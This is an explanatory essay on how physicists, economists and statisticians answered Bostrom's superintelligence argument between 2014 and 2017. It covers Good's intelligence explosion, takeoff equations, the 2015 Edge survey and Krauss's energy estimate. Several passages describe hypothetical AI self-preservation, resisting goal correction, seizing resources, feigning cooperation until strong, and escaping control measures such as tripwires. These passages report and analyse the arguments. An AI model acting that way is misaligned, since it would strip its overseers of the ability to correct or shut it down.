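# How physicists, economists and statisticians received the superintelligence argument, 2014 to 2017

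## What the superintelligence argument claimed in 2014 and who was asked to judge it

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field. In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. He argued that people may one day build a superintelligent machine, that it could escape their control, and that they should learn how to control it before they build it. Until then people had discussed the subject mostly in conference papers, blogs and a few popular books. The book brought it to scientists outside AI, and between 2014 and 2017 some physicists, economists and statisticians replied in blog posts, essays, papers and public debates.

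### From Good to AlphaGo

The central idea came from the statistician I. J. Good, who broke German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War and later became a professor of statistics at Virginia Tech. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) describes a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He had described the mechanism as early as 1959, according to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces a passage in which he expected the first such machine to use artificial neural circuitry and thought it more probable than not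 that someone would build it within the twentieth century.

Good called this machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that those who quote Good often leave out this proviso. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. Barrat found a biographical note from 1998 among Good's papers, in which Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover.

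The main dates after that are these:

- November and December 2008: Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts. The two met again for a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.
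- May 2014: Stephen Hawking and three other scientists published a newspaper warning about advanced AI.
- July 2014: *Superintelligence* came out in Britain, with an American edition in September. Hanson posted his objection to it on 24 July.
- August 2014: the entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended the book and warned publicly about AI.
- January 2015: the website Edge published the answers to its annual question, which that year was about machines that think.
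- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

### The argument step by step

Bostrom spread his premises over several chapters. In order, they run roughly like this:

1. Machines can reach human-level general ability, perhaps by the middle of this century. This is an empirical forecast.
2. At some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself begins to do most of the work of improving it. How far that point lies from human level is partly an empirical question and partly an economic one.
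3. The takeoff, meaning the passage from human level to superintelligence, may then be fast (minutes to days) or moderate (months or years). Slow, in Bostrom's terms, means decades or centuries. The claim is economic, since it depends on the returns to effort.
4. The first project through may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. It could then form a singleton, a single decision-making power at the top of the world order. Economics and politics both bear on this.
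5. Intelligence and final goals can vary independently. This is the orthogonality thesis, and it is philosophical.
6. Most final goals give a capable agent reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, which is philosophical too and leans on decision theory.
7. People therefore need to solve the control problem in advance: how to make sure that a system much more capable than its makers does what they intend. This conclusion also rests on a judgment about engineering, namely that nobody could correct a badly chosen goal afterwards.

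Bostrom hedged the forecasts heavily. In his summary of expert opinion, which Brundage quotes in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), human-level machine intelligence has a "fairly sizeable chance of being developed by mid-century" and might arrive much sooner or much later. In the same summary, outcomes as bad as human extinction have "a significant chance". The hedging makes the argument hard to refute, because a critic has to show that a step is so unlikely that preparation is a waste of effort, which is harder than showing that it is uncertain.

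### Machines in 2014

The first step of the argument was hard to accept in 2014. Katja Grace, a researcher who led a weekly online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarised its survey of AI in *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014). Programs played most board games very well, although the best Go programs still played like strong amateurs. Programs also did useful work in route-finding, machine translation, face recognition, scheduling and hearing aids. Tasks that people find intellectually demanding had often turned out to be easy for machines, while things people do without thinking, such as identifying objects, had been hard.

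The forecasting record was also poor. Experts in the 1940s expected human-level AI in about twenty years. Thorn, a philosopher at Düsseldorf, repeated the book's observation in his review that the expected date had since receded by one year per year. Good's deadline had passed. Dan Gordon's *Machine Smart* (2015), a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, shows how the technology looked to an informed sceptic. Gordon, who had worked in AI in the 1980s, went to a showcase for Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and saw the same endless training and retraining he remembered from thirty years before. He accepted that intelligence might emerge from scale alone, through more computing power, larger models and more examples, but considered this an old hope of the field. The large language models of the following decade were broadly developed in this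 way.

*Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* points to a DeepMind program, published in 2015, that learned Atari video games on its own and reached superhuman skill at several of them, and then to DeepMind's AlphaGo. Physicists writing in the autumn of 2014 and those writing after March 2016 therefore had different evidence about what machines could learn.

Some critics did not accept this first step. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2013), agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would come gradually, but was surprised that Hanson found one plausible at all.

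### Growth and who profits from it

For the takeoff Bostrom uses a one-line model, which Grace sets out in *Superintelligence 6* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. The equation is true by definition, so its predictions depend on what one assumes about the two terms. Suppose that after the crossover the effort comes from the system and grows in proportion to its intelligence. With constant recalcitrance, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the growth rate is proportional to the square of intelligence and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. No physical system could follow that curve to the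 end, but one that followed it for a while would take off very abruptly.

Bostrom expects effort to rise, first because success attracts money and later because the machine helps improve itself. He also expects recalcitrance to stay level or fall for a time, since a project could buy far more hardware and a machine that reads fast could take in the contents of the internet. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks likely, but he does not rule out a slow one. Gordon's review attributes to Bostrom a prediction of self-improvement within "seconds or hours or days, not months or years", which is a stronger claim than Bostrom made.

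Grace rewrote the chapter as a ten-step argument and did not think it held. She had to add premises of her own to make it work, including that recalcitrance would not grow much between crossover and superintelligence. She also tried to picture a crossover in a real organisation. If Google made its search engine ten per cent faster, and its staff spent half a per cent of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05 per cent of its working time. Its next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast, which is a very weak feedback loop. She also looked at renewable energy for evidence that extra funding speeds up progress, and found surprisingly little relationship. She acknowledged that one technology is weak evidence, but Bostrom had offered no measurements to support the opposite view. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher whom Brundage quotes, suspected that the exponentially growing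 complexity that limits human brains might also limit machines.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) had already framed the issue as one of returns on investment, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and because a small share of these were delayed, the reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for the physicists to shut it down. With the same multiplication factor but no delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, a factor below one means that self-improvement dies out. A factor just above one means faster growth across the whole economy, roughly the view Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson. An explosion needs a factor well above one and a short delay.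 Yudkowsky did not claim to know the value, but he thought the problem looked more like economics than like physics or computer science, so economists could take up this part of the argument with their own tools.

The mathematics is still unsettled in 2026, though AI now helps with AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, and that how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes is pivotal.

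A fast takeoff matters mostly for its effect on the balance of power. In a comment on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post on decisive strategic advantage, the computer scientist Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. Even if the team became 10,000 times as productive, it would have only a modest fraction of world output, and at 1,000 times it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could give someone a decisive lead, especially if it took others by surprise. Without such speed, he saw little reason to think AI was exceptional. The effect on the balance of power may also depend on which feedback loop drives the improvement. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought distinguishes three and expects the one that runs through the whole industrial base to spread power more widely than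 the others.

### What a superintelligence would pursue

Bostrom had published the two theses about goals earlier, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a philosopher's commentary, criticizes the book for never defining "final goal". By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He leaves open whether a fully rational being would also have to be good. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future suffering except what falls on a Tuesday. Bostrom allows that such a man may be irrational but argues that he could still be a superb planner.

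Bostrom admits small exceptions, such as a mind that wants to be stupid, which would not stay intelligent for long. More important, the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so it implies nothing about which goals engineers would choose or how easily they could install them. A critic who expects engineers to choose sensible goals has therefore not refuted the thesis, and still has to argue that they would succeed in installing those goals.

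Instrumental convergence starts from the fact that some things help with nearly any goal. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi need not value its own survival, but it would calculate fewer digits if someone switched it off and more if it had more hardware. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could keep using resources to recount them if no other action served its goal better.

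Bostrom limits this claim too. He writes that agents without easy ways to gather resources may not find it worthwhile, and that rivals of similar power complicate the picture in ways nobody fully understands. The case for unlimited acquisition is clearest for a singleton. An economist who denies that one system could pull far ahead of the rest therefore also weakens the conclusion about resources, even without discussing goals.

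Bostrom infers from the two theses that good behaviour in a weak system proves little. The pi machine might cooperate with people because cooperation yields more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its conduct "would instantly take a sinister turn", and it would have reason to resist any correction of its goal. Bostrom considers two kinds of remedy. Developers could limit what the system can do, for instance by isolating it or fitting tripwires that shut it down at signs of danger, or they could give it goals that include human interests. Thorn found Bostrom convincing on why limits alone may fail. But good goals are hard to state. Brundage repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI told to keep people safe and happy entombs everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

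### Who replied

Quantitative scientists outside AI are defined here as physicists, economists and statisticians who work with measurement, mathematical models or probability and who were not AI researchers when they took up the argument. This excludes Bengio. Two cases are borderline. Hanson was an AI researcher for nine years before he became an economist, and his objection draws on both careers, but he counts as an economist here because he argued chiefly from how innovation spreads through an economy. The other is a professor of machine learning who did not call himself an AI researcher. He counts as a statistician because machine learning is largely estimation from data.

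Good was a statistician, and Bostrom had studied physics and mathematics before his doctorate in philosophy. Thorn nevertheless thought Bostrom's book best suited readers with philosophical training and some knowledge of decision theory.

All the replies come from people who chose to write or whom an editor or organiser invited. Edge asked well-known thinkers for short essays, and bloggers wrote when they had something to object to. A physicist who read the book and simply agreed, or lost interest, published nothing. The replies are therefore not a random sample of any discipline, and nobody can tell from them what share of economists or physicists held a given view. Some people who joined the public argument also did not answer Bostrom's own version of it. Brundage complained in 2015 that numerous newspaper and magazine pieces tried to debunk the worry by listing the limits of existing AI,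 when Bostrom's point was that safety research might need the decades that remained.

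## Physicists' warnings and the 2015 Edge survey

In May 2014, two months before Bostrom's book came out, the British newspaper *The Independent* published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a short article by four scientists. Three were physicists: Stephen Hawking of Cambridge, and Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek of MIT. Wilczek had won a Nobel Prize in 2004 for work on the strong nuclear force. The fourth, Stuart Russell, was a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a well-known AI textbook. Prompted by a new Hollywood film about an all-powerful machine, they warned readers not to dismiss the idea as science fiction.

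### The argument from physics

Hawking and his co-authors began with recent products, among them self-driving cars, IBM's *Jeopardy!* program and the assistants on people's phones. They expected these to look small beside what the coming decades would bring. In the near term they worried about weapons that choose their own targets, and in the medium term about disruption to the economy. Their argument about the long term goes roughly like this:

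1. No physical law rules out an arrangement of particles that computes better than the particles in a human brain.
2. A machine with superhuman intelligence could improve its own design again and again, as Good proposed in 1965, so an explosive transition is possible.
3. Such a machine could outsmart financial markets, out-invent researchers, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that nobody understands.
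4. In the short term the effects of AI depend on who controls it. In the long term they depend on whether anyone can.
5. The result could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes is studying it. People should therefore start now.

The four imagined a message from a superior alien civilisation saying it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that nobody would simply reply with a promise to leave the lights on, yet this was more or less how people were treating AI.

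One of the institutes they named was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk* describes Hawking, Russell and Tegmark as advisers to the centre, a connection the newspaper left out of its biographical notes. The op-ed was therefore partly an appeal by people who already supported the cause. This does not weaken its argument, but readers who took it as an independent judgment by physicists were mistaken.

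Hawking put the warning more starkly in a BBC interview in December 2014, when he said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". According to Tech.co's *Google's Artificial Intelligence Speaks, and She's a Woman*, he and the interviewer were discussing the technology he used to communicate. Edge's *Book excerpt* (2016) adds that Hawking found the primitive AI of the day useful but feared a later stage, when machines could improve themselves independently. *Should we be afraid of AI?*, a sceptical essay by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, quotes the BBC remark as a sign of how seriously people had come to take Good's intelligence explosion. The remark adds no argument to the op-ed, but it made headlines around the world, and many of the replies that followed addressed that one sentence.

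### What the premise leaves open

The first step contains two claims, that ordinary matter can think and that it can think better than a human brain does. The existence of human brains shows only the first, although it would be odd if evolution had stopped exactly at the limit. Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, gave a physical reason for the second in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015). He argued that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of "wet" brains, perhaps to about what people already have, and that silicon computers do not face those limits.

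So the premise is sound, but it doesn't establish when such a machine might be built. No physical law forbids a crewed flight to another star either, and nobody can predict a launch date from that. The comparison with aliens obscures this gap because the aliens announce when they will arrive. They are also already on their way, whereas people would have to build the machine and could in principle decide not to. At least one of the four did have a view on timing. *The Kingdom of Machines*, a blog post about the op-ed, cites an article by the journalist James Hamblin in which Wilczek expected existential risks from intelligent machines within a very short time. The op-ed itself offers little evidence about timing apart from recent products and heavy investment.

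The speed of self-improvement is also an open question. A physically possible machine could still improve itself very slowly if, in Yudkowsky's terms, the returns on each improvement were low.

The op-ed lists things that a superintelligent machine could do to markets and governments but does not explain what would motivate it to do them. It does not use Bostrom's orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, which were already in print. A reader who knew only the op-ed could reasonably have objected that a clever machine need not want anything.

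### "The Myth of AI"

Such objections appeared in November 2014 on Edge, a website where scientists and writers publish and discuss short essays. In *The Myth Of AI* (2014) the computer scientist Jaron Lanier answered the warnings of Hawking and Musk. He objected to the story told about the algorithms, not to the algorithms themselves, and compared it to a religion in which a supreme being will soon arrive and run the world. He argued that this story leads to overpromising and then to collapses in funding, and that it hides the people whose work the programs need, such as the translators whose texts machine translation relies on.

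Lanier asked readers to imagine cheap printed drones that fly around killing people. He thought it made little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm sent them out, because the harm comes from the drones. He concluded that society should worry about controlling drones.

John Brockman, the editor of Edge, named Bostrom's book as one reason for the renewed debate and invited comments of up to 500 words. Eighteen people replied, including the physicists Lee Smolin, Neil Gershenfeld and Lawrence Krauss. Smolin was puzzled that those who worried about AI seemed to offer only "a prediction based on Moore's law", the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Lanier had made a related point in the talk, that someone who is accelerating cannot tell when they will arrive unless they know how far they have to go.

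A few days later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, published a rebuttal, *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). It denies that MIRI or Bostrom had argued from Moore's law. It says that some branches of AI had advanced quickly and others had not, so there was no single curve to extend, and that MIRI's own estimates covered a very wide range of dates. It also cites a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median answers gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2024, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. Bostrom and the rebuttal's author put more weight on later years than these medians did.

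MIRI's case for starting in 2014 was that making such systems safe looked harder than managing climate change and would take several decades of preparation. The op-ed lacks this step. The case for starting early depends on how long preparation takes compared with the time left before such systems arrive. On the survey's median figures, a research programme that began in 2014 had an even chance of finishing too late if it needed 36 years, and a one in ten chance if it needed ten. A critic can still argue that arrival is much further off, that the work would go quickly, or that nobody can usefully begin before they know what kind of machine they are dealing with. The rebuttal has no answer to the last of these objections.

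The psychologist Steven Pinker thought that stories about AI takeovers project the psychology of ambitious males onto intelligence, although being smart is not the same as wanting something. MIRI welcomed this as agreement with the orthogonality thesis, but answered with instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine can seek control over resources without any lust for power. It replied to Lanier that one might as well credit humanity's rule over the planet to human muscles. This reply is fair, since a drone is a much bigger problem if nobody can outwit it than if anyone can.

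The blog post *why should our early 21st century conception of computation fully encompass natural intelligence* (2015) quotes Smolin's second objection at length. He compared the hope that the mechanisms of intelligence would "arise by chance in a large enough network of computers" to a short cut in physics. Physicists who cannot explain why the universe has the laws it has can invent a vast collection of universes in which one like ours turns up at random.

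As a forecast about ability, this now looks wrong. Engineers have since built very large networks with broad abilities without first learning how brains produce such abilities. But those abilities came from training, not chance. Training changes a network in small steps that each slightly improve its predictions, and the multiverse story includes no such process.

### The question for 2015

Edge asks its contributors one question every January. By Edge's count, Brockman's question *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) drew 186 responses totaling 131,500 words, or about 700 words each. Going by the professions in Edge's list of contributors, 22 of the writers were physicists, astrophysicists or cosmologists. Marcelo Gleiser, who held a chair in natural philosophy, and Seth Lloyd, who held one in quantum mechanical engineering, also belong in this group.

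The contributors did not see one another's answers before submitting their own, as the AI researcher Steve Omohundro mentions in *Edge Essay* (2015). The answers are therefore independent, but nobody had to respond to an objection. The contributors also all had the same prompt, in which Brockman mentioned Bostrom's superintelligence, a book by Rees about existential risks, and Hawking's sentence about the end of the human race. He then asked whether AIs would expect civil rights, whether they have feelings and what kind of government they would choose, so a physicist who wrote about consciousness was answering part of the question.

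Many of the contributors also knew Brockman, a literary agent. The psychologist Alison Gopnik disclosed in a newspaper column about the survey that he represented her. Another contributor, Sheizaf Rafaeli, wrote that many of those who answer are close friends of Brockman's.

### How soon and how fast

The theoretical physicist Carlo Rovelli accepted the op-ed's premise more bluntly than its four writers had. In *Just Other Natural Creatures Of A Natural World*, he replied that a thinking machine is of course possible, since a boy and a girl can make one in a few months, and that anyone who denies it must believe in something like black magic. But he compared the gap between the best computers and a child's brain to the gap between a drop of water and the Pacific Ocean and, contrary to the op-ed, called any discussion of how to deal with thinking machines "totally premature".

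Rovelli's example of a Ferrari reconciles these two points. A Ferrari is only a pile of metal and other materials, but nearly all the difficulty of making one lies in arranging them. His argument is weaker for giving no estimate of how long the arranging would take. By late 2026 language models converse, write programs and reason well enough that his drop-of-water comparison no longer describes how far they are from people in those abilities. Rovelli also had in mind something that "thinks and feels like we do", and the success of language models does not settle whether machines can feel.

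John Mather, a NASA astrophysicist and Nobel laureate, concluded from the same premise that general AI would arrive "fairly soon". In *It's Going To Be A Wild Ride* (2015), he argued that it would because companies were investing trillions of dollars in electronics and trillions more awaited the winners. He agreed with some experts that nobody understands intelligence well enough to build it, but pointed out that a set of 46 chromosomes directs the construction of a brain without understanding it either. He wrote that progress might be delayed for a while if chips stopped getting cheaper, "but time is long".

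The chromosomes are an imperfect example, because evolution took billions of years to find them. Still, Mather's reasoning about the date has held up better than the other physicists'. Money and computing power drove the next decade's progress, and nobody needed a finished theory of intelligence first. But "fairly soon" is too vague to count as an accurate forecast.

Freeman Dyson answered in three sentences. He did not believe that thinking machines existed or were likely in the foreseeable future (Dyson 2015). If he was wrong, as he said he often was, his thoughts on the matter were irrelevant, and if he was right, the question itself was irrelevant. This argument overlooks people who are unsure. Someone who admits to being wrong often should allow some chance of being wrong here too, and precautions are meant for that case.

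In the same survey, DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, also thought human-level AI was a long way off. They expected the remaining problems to take a generation of talented researchers. Unlike Rovelli, they saw this as useful time for working on safety and ethics.

Tegmark, who co-wrote the op-ed, tried to supply a date in *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015). He reported that most of the AI researchers at a recent conference put the odds of AI matching humans on all cognitive tasks within our lifetime above 50%. This is at least the right kind of evidence, although researchers who attend a conference on the future of AI probably expect more of it than their colleagues who don't. Tegmark presented the figure as one of eight replies to loud and ill-informed views. In another, he answered the claim that machines cannot control humans by arguing that humans control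 tigers because they are smarter, not stronger, and so may lose control if they stop being the smartest.

Rees thought the disagreement was about timescale. He wrote that few people doubt machines will surpass more and more human abilities, and that cautious people expect this to take centuries rather than decades. Either is an instant, he argued, compared with the billions of years ahead, when machines will do most of the thinking. That long view is natural for a cosmologist, but someone deciding what research to fund in 2015 needed to know whether to expect decades or centuries, and Rees did not offer a way to find out.

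Physicists also disagreed about the hardware. Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, wrote in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015) that a simple calculation showed supercomputers already had the processing power of a human brain. Krauss looked at energy instead and thought computers were many decades from matching the brain's low power consumption.

Views on speed differed just as much. In "Designed Intelligence" (2015), Paul Davies, a theoretical physicist at Arizona State University, predicted that smarter systems would soon replace human designers and set off "a runaway process of complexification". He gave no reason why the process should run away. In "Yes, But" (2015), Gershenfeld, a physicist at MIT, wrote that disruptive technologies grow exponentially from the beginning, but nobody notices the first doublings because the numbers are small. When the numbers get large,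 the growth looks like a revolution, and exaggerated hopes and warnings follow. Limits to growth usually set in at about the same time, which is a reason to be cautious about predictions like Davies's.

Gershenfeld's pattern is a good reason not to mistake a visible surge for a change in the underlying trend. But it does not show where the limit lies, and if the curve flattened far above human ability, people would still face the control problem.

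### Wilczek on incentives

Wilczek's answer to Edge, *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence* (2015), discusses motive, which the op-ed did not. It begins with Francis Crick's hypothesis that mind emerges from matter. If that is true, Wilczek argued, all intelligence is machine intelligence, and natural and artificial minds differ only in how they come about. He granted that this difference is substantial. Brains use huge numbers of noisy, analogue neurons in parallel, while most computers carry out much faster digital steps one after another. But the difference was shrinking as engineers built neural networks in silicon and people relied on their laptops for memory and mathematics.

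His second observation is that AI comes from a particular human culture and reflects its values, so its arrival is not like an alien invasion. This fits poorly with the op-ed he had signed, which used the analogy of a message from alien visitors.

Wilczek's third observation starts from David Hume's claim that reason is the slave of the passions. By passions, Hume meant roughly all motives that do not come from reasoning. Wilczek applied this to machines: "Incentives, not abstract logic, drive behavior." However well a machine reasons, its behavior will depend on what its makers reward or build in. This is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

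Wilczek thought bad incentives were most likely in the armed forces. The makers of an autonomous weapon or a military command system want it to notice threats and fight them well, but if these sensible aims go "even slightly awry", they turn into paranoia and aggression. He warned that researchers might find they had made possible armies of clever, vicious paranoiacs. He considered this the most plausible way for powerful AI to go wrong, because militaries have vast resources, invest heavily in AI, feel compelled to compete, and themselves anticipate possible threats and prepare to combat them.

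He did not explain how alertness becomes paranoia, but arithmetic shows one way. Suppose that one in every 10,000 situations a system examines is a real attack, and that the system recognises 99% of attacks but mistakes 1% of harmless situations for attacks. It will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. Designers who are afraid of missing an attack will make it more sensitive, which adds false alarms. If the other side has a similar system, that system will treat each reaction to a false alarm as a threat.

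This danger requires much less than Bostrom's, because the machines do not have to improve themselves, outgrow the rest of the world or even be smarter than people. The op-ed had listed autonomous weapons as a near-term worry, separate from the long-term loss of control, and Wilczek's answer connects the two. It also suggests a different remedy, which is restraint by the states that buy such systems. Wilczek wrote that the military route "seems to me the most plausible" and gave his reasons, but he offered no evidence that it is likelier than the others.

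Tegmark discussed motive more generally, as Bostrom had. He argued that people do not usually hate ants but will destroy an anthill if it is on the site where they want to build a hydroelectric dam. Rees likewise allowed that a "hyper-computer" might have goals "utterly orthogonal to human wishes" or treat people as an encumbrance.

The clearest denial came from Mark Pagel, an evolutionary biologist. In *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* (2015), he argued that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or reproduce, and that computers do not mind being switched off. Replying directly to Hawking, he concluded that AI would not end the human race. However, the instrumental convergence thesis does not depend on machines having an evolved fear of death, which Pagel is right to say they lack.

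### Answers about minds

Several physicists devoted most of their space to what thinking is, Smolin most thoroughly. In *Our Concept Of Nature* (2015) he distinguished thinking as logical reasoning, which some machines already do, from thinking as having a mind, with experiences, intentions and emotions. He took the question in the second sense and answered that a machine with a mind must be possible, since minds are part of nature. But he expected that building one would have to wait until physicists understood first what a living thing is and then what a mind is.

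Smolin sketched such an account in the rest of his answer. Physics describes particles by their relations to other particles, such as position, charge and force. He suggested that some processes also have internal properties that no measurement can reveal and that one could know only by being the process. The experience of seeing red might be an internal property of certain events in the brain.

None of this bears on whether a machine could be dangerous. Bostrom's argument concerns intelligence in something like Smolin's first sense, which a machine could have without any experiences. A machine without experiences could also seize resources as effectively as one with them.

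Sean Carroll, then a theoretical physicist at Caltech, came close to the op-ed's premise in *We Are All Machines That Think* (2015). He wrote that physicists have a complete list of the particles and forces that make up the matter we see around us, that this list leaves no room for a life force, and that people are themselves thinking machines. He also discussed brain implants, robots that behave more like people once they have arms and a face, and the fading line between humans and their devices. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser similarly suggested that gadgets and medicine had already made people transhuman, according to a summary by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo on Edge's page. Neither Carroll's essay nor this summary of Gleiser mentions the possibility that a machine might act against its makers.

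Davies wanted to drop the word "artificial". He expected designers to grow neural circuits from genetically modified cells and link them so closely that separate selves would disappear. Almost all the traditional questions about the dangers of AI would then be "transcended". Yet in one of his three possible futures, people decide for ethical reasons not to enhance themselves and agree to let the new intelligence take the lead, which Bostrom feared might happen without anyone's consent.

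In *Thinking about People Who Think like Machines* (2015), Haim Harari, a physicist and former president of the Weizmann Institute, wrote that some "prominent scientific gurus" were scared of a world controlled by thinking machines, but he was not sure the fear was valid. He was more worried about people who follow rules without common sense, like the translator who converted a view of approximately 100 miles to one of approximately 160.934 kilometres. He regarded common sense and the ability to ask meaningful questions as human prerogatives "so far". That observation describes the machines of 2015 and is no reason to expect the situation to last.

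In *Any Questions?* (2015), Sarah Demers, a particle physicist at Yale, assumed for the sake of argument that machines can think. She wondered what they would ask about the universe, given that current theories do not account for the 96% of it that is dark matter and dark energy.

### Sorting the answers

The table sorts eleven of the physicists' answers by how each physicist treats the danger from thinking machines. An answer counts as a warning if the physicist treats serious harm from such machines as a real possibility, and as unworried if the physicist raises the danger, or the whole question, only to set it aside. The other answers give no verdict on danger. They count as changing the question if the physicist asks instead about the nature of minds or the line between people and machines, and as taking no position if the physicist only speculates about thinking machines.

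| Position | Number | Physicists |
|---|---|---|
| Warns | 4 | Mather, Rees, Tegmark, Wilczek |
| Is unworried | 3 | Dyson, Harari, Rovelli |
| Changes the question | 3 | Carroll, Davies, Smolin |
| Takes no position | 1 | Demers |

Some of these placements are debatable. Rees sounds almost serene about a future that belongs to machines, and Harari spends most of his answer on people. Adding Krauss and Gordon Kane, a particle physicist at the University of Michigan, would also make the unworried outnumber those who warned. In *What Do I Think About Machines That Think?*, Kane thought harmful decisions by machines were probably no more dangerous than harmful decisions by humans. Krauss began *What, Me Worry?* (2015) by saying that he did not share most of the concerns.

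None of the eleven mentioned Bostrom, although his name was in the prompt. Tegmark and Rees discussed goals that conflict with human ones, and Wilczek discussed how such goals might arise. The three unworried physicists did not discuss goals. Rovelli and Dyson argued that thinking machines were a long way off, and Harari pointed to the limits of existing machines. To reject Bostrom's conclusion on those grounds, they would have had to show that there was more time left than preparation would take, and none of them tried.

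In his own answer to the survey, *A Difficult Topic* (2015), Bostrom complained that people form opinions on the subject too quickly and fit any complex new idea to a familiar cliché. He wrote that many senior intellectuals did not yet know the recent work on superintelligence. His criticisms fairly describe much of what the physicists sent in, but with about 700 words each and a prompt about civil rights and feelings, they had little room or encouragement to work through a long book. Krauss and Raphael Bousso, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, took a more quantitative approach. Krauss estimated how long it would take for computers to run on as little power as a brain, and Bousso used probability to argue against a long future dominated by machines.

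## Lawrence Krauss's calculation that brain-scale computing was 120 years away

Krauss, then a theoretical physicist at Arizona State University, based part of his answer to Edge on what he called a simple physics thought experiment. He calculated from the electricity that computers used in 2015 that they would take about 120 years to match the human brain.

### The calculation

Krauss reasoned like this:

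1. With the electronics of 2015, a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (10¹³ watts). That is within a factor of two of all the power humanity uses.
2. The brain uses about 10 watts, so the computer needs 10¹² times as much.
3. Over the previous decade, the amount of computing that a machine does per watt had doubled about every three years.
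4. Closing the gap takes about 40 doublings, or 120 years, even if Moore's law continues.

The arithmetic is right, since 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹² and 40 doublings of three years each end in 2135. Krauss added that each doubling requires a fairly radical change in technology, and that 40 in a row were extremely unlikely unless computers worked in an essentially different way.

Apart from these practical difficulties, Krauss could imagine "no other impediment in principle" to a self-aware machine. He looked forward to learning which questions it would find interesting and when a machine would first win a Nobel Prize. In the Big Think interview *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Fear a Robot Apocalypse*, he said that the highest forms of consciousness on the planet might one day not be purely biological, and that this was not necessarily bad. He also expected people to stay in control. The energy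 calculation is therefore the essay's only real argument that such machines are a long way off.

### The missing number

Krauss gave no source for the 10 terawatts and did not say how many operations per second he credited to the brain. The result depends on that number, because

power needed = operations per second in the brain / operations per second that a computer performs per watt

An operation here is one piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

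In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017) estimated that the brain performs around 10¹⁸ operations per second and wrote that a desktop computer needed about 75 watts to perform 10¹³. At that rate, matching the brain would take 100,000 desktops drawing 7.5 megawatts, less than a millionth of the power Krauss estimated.

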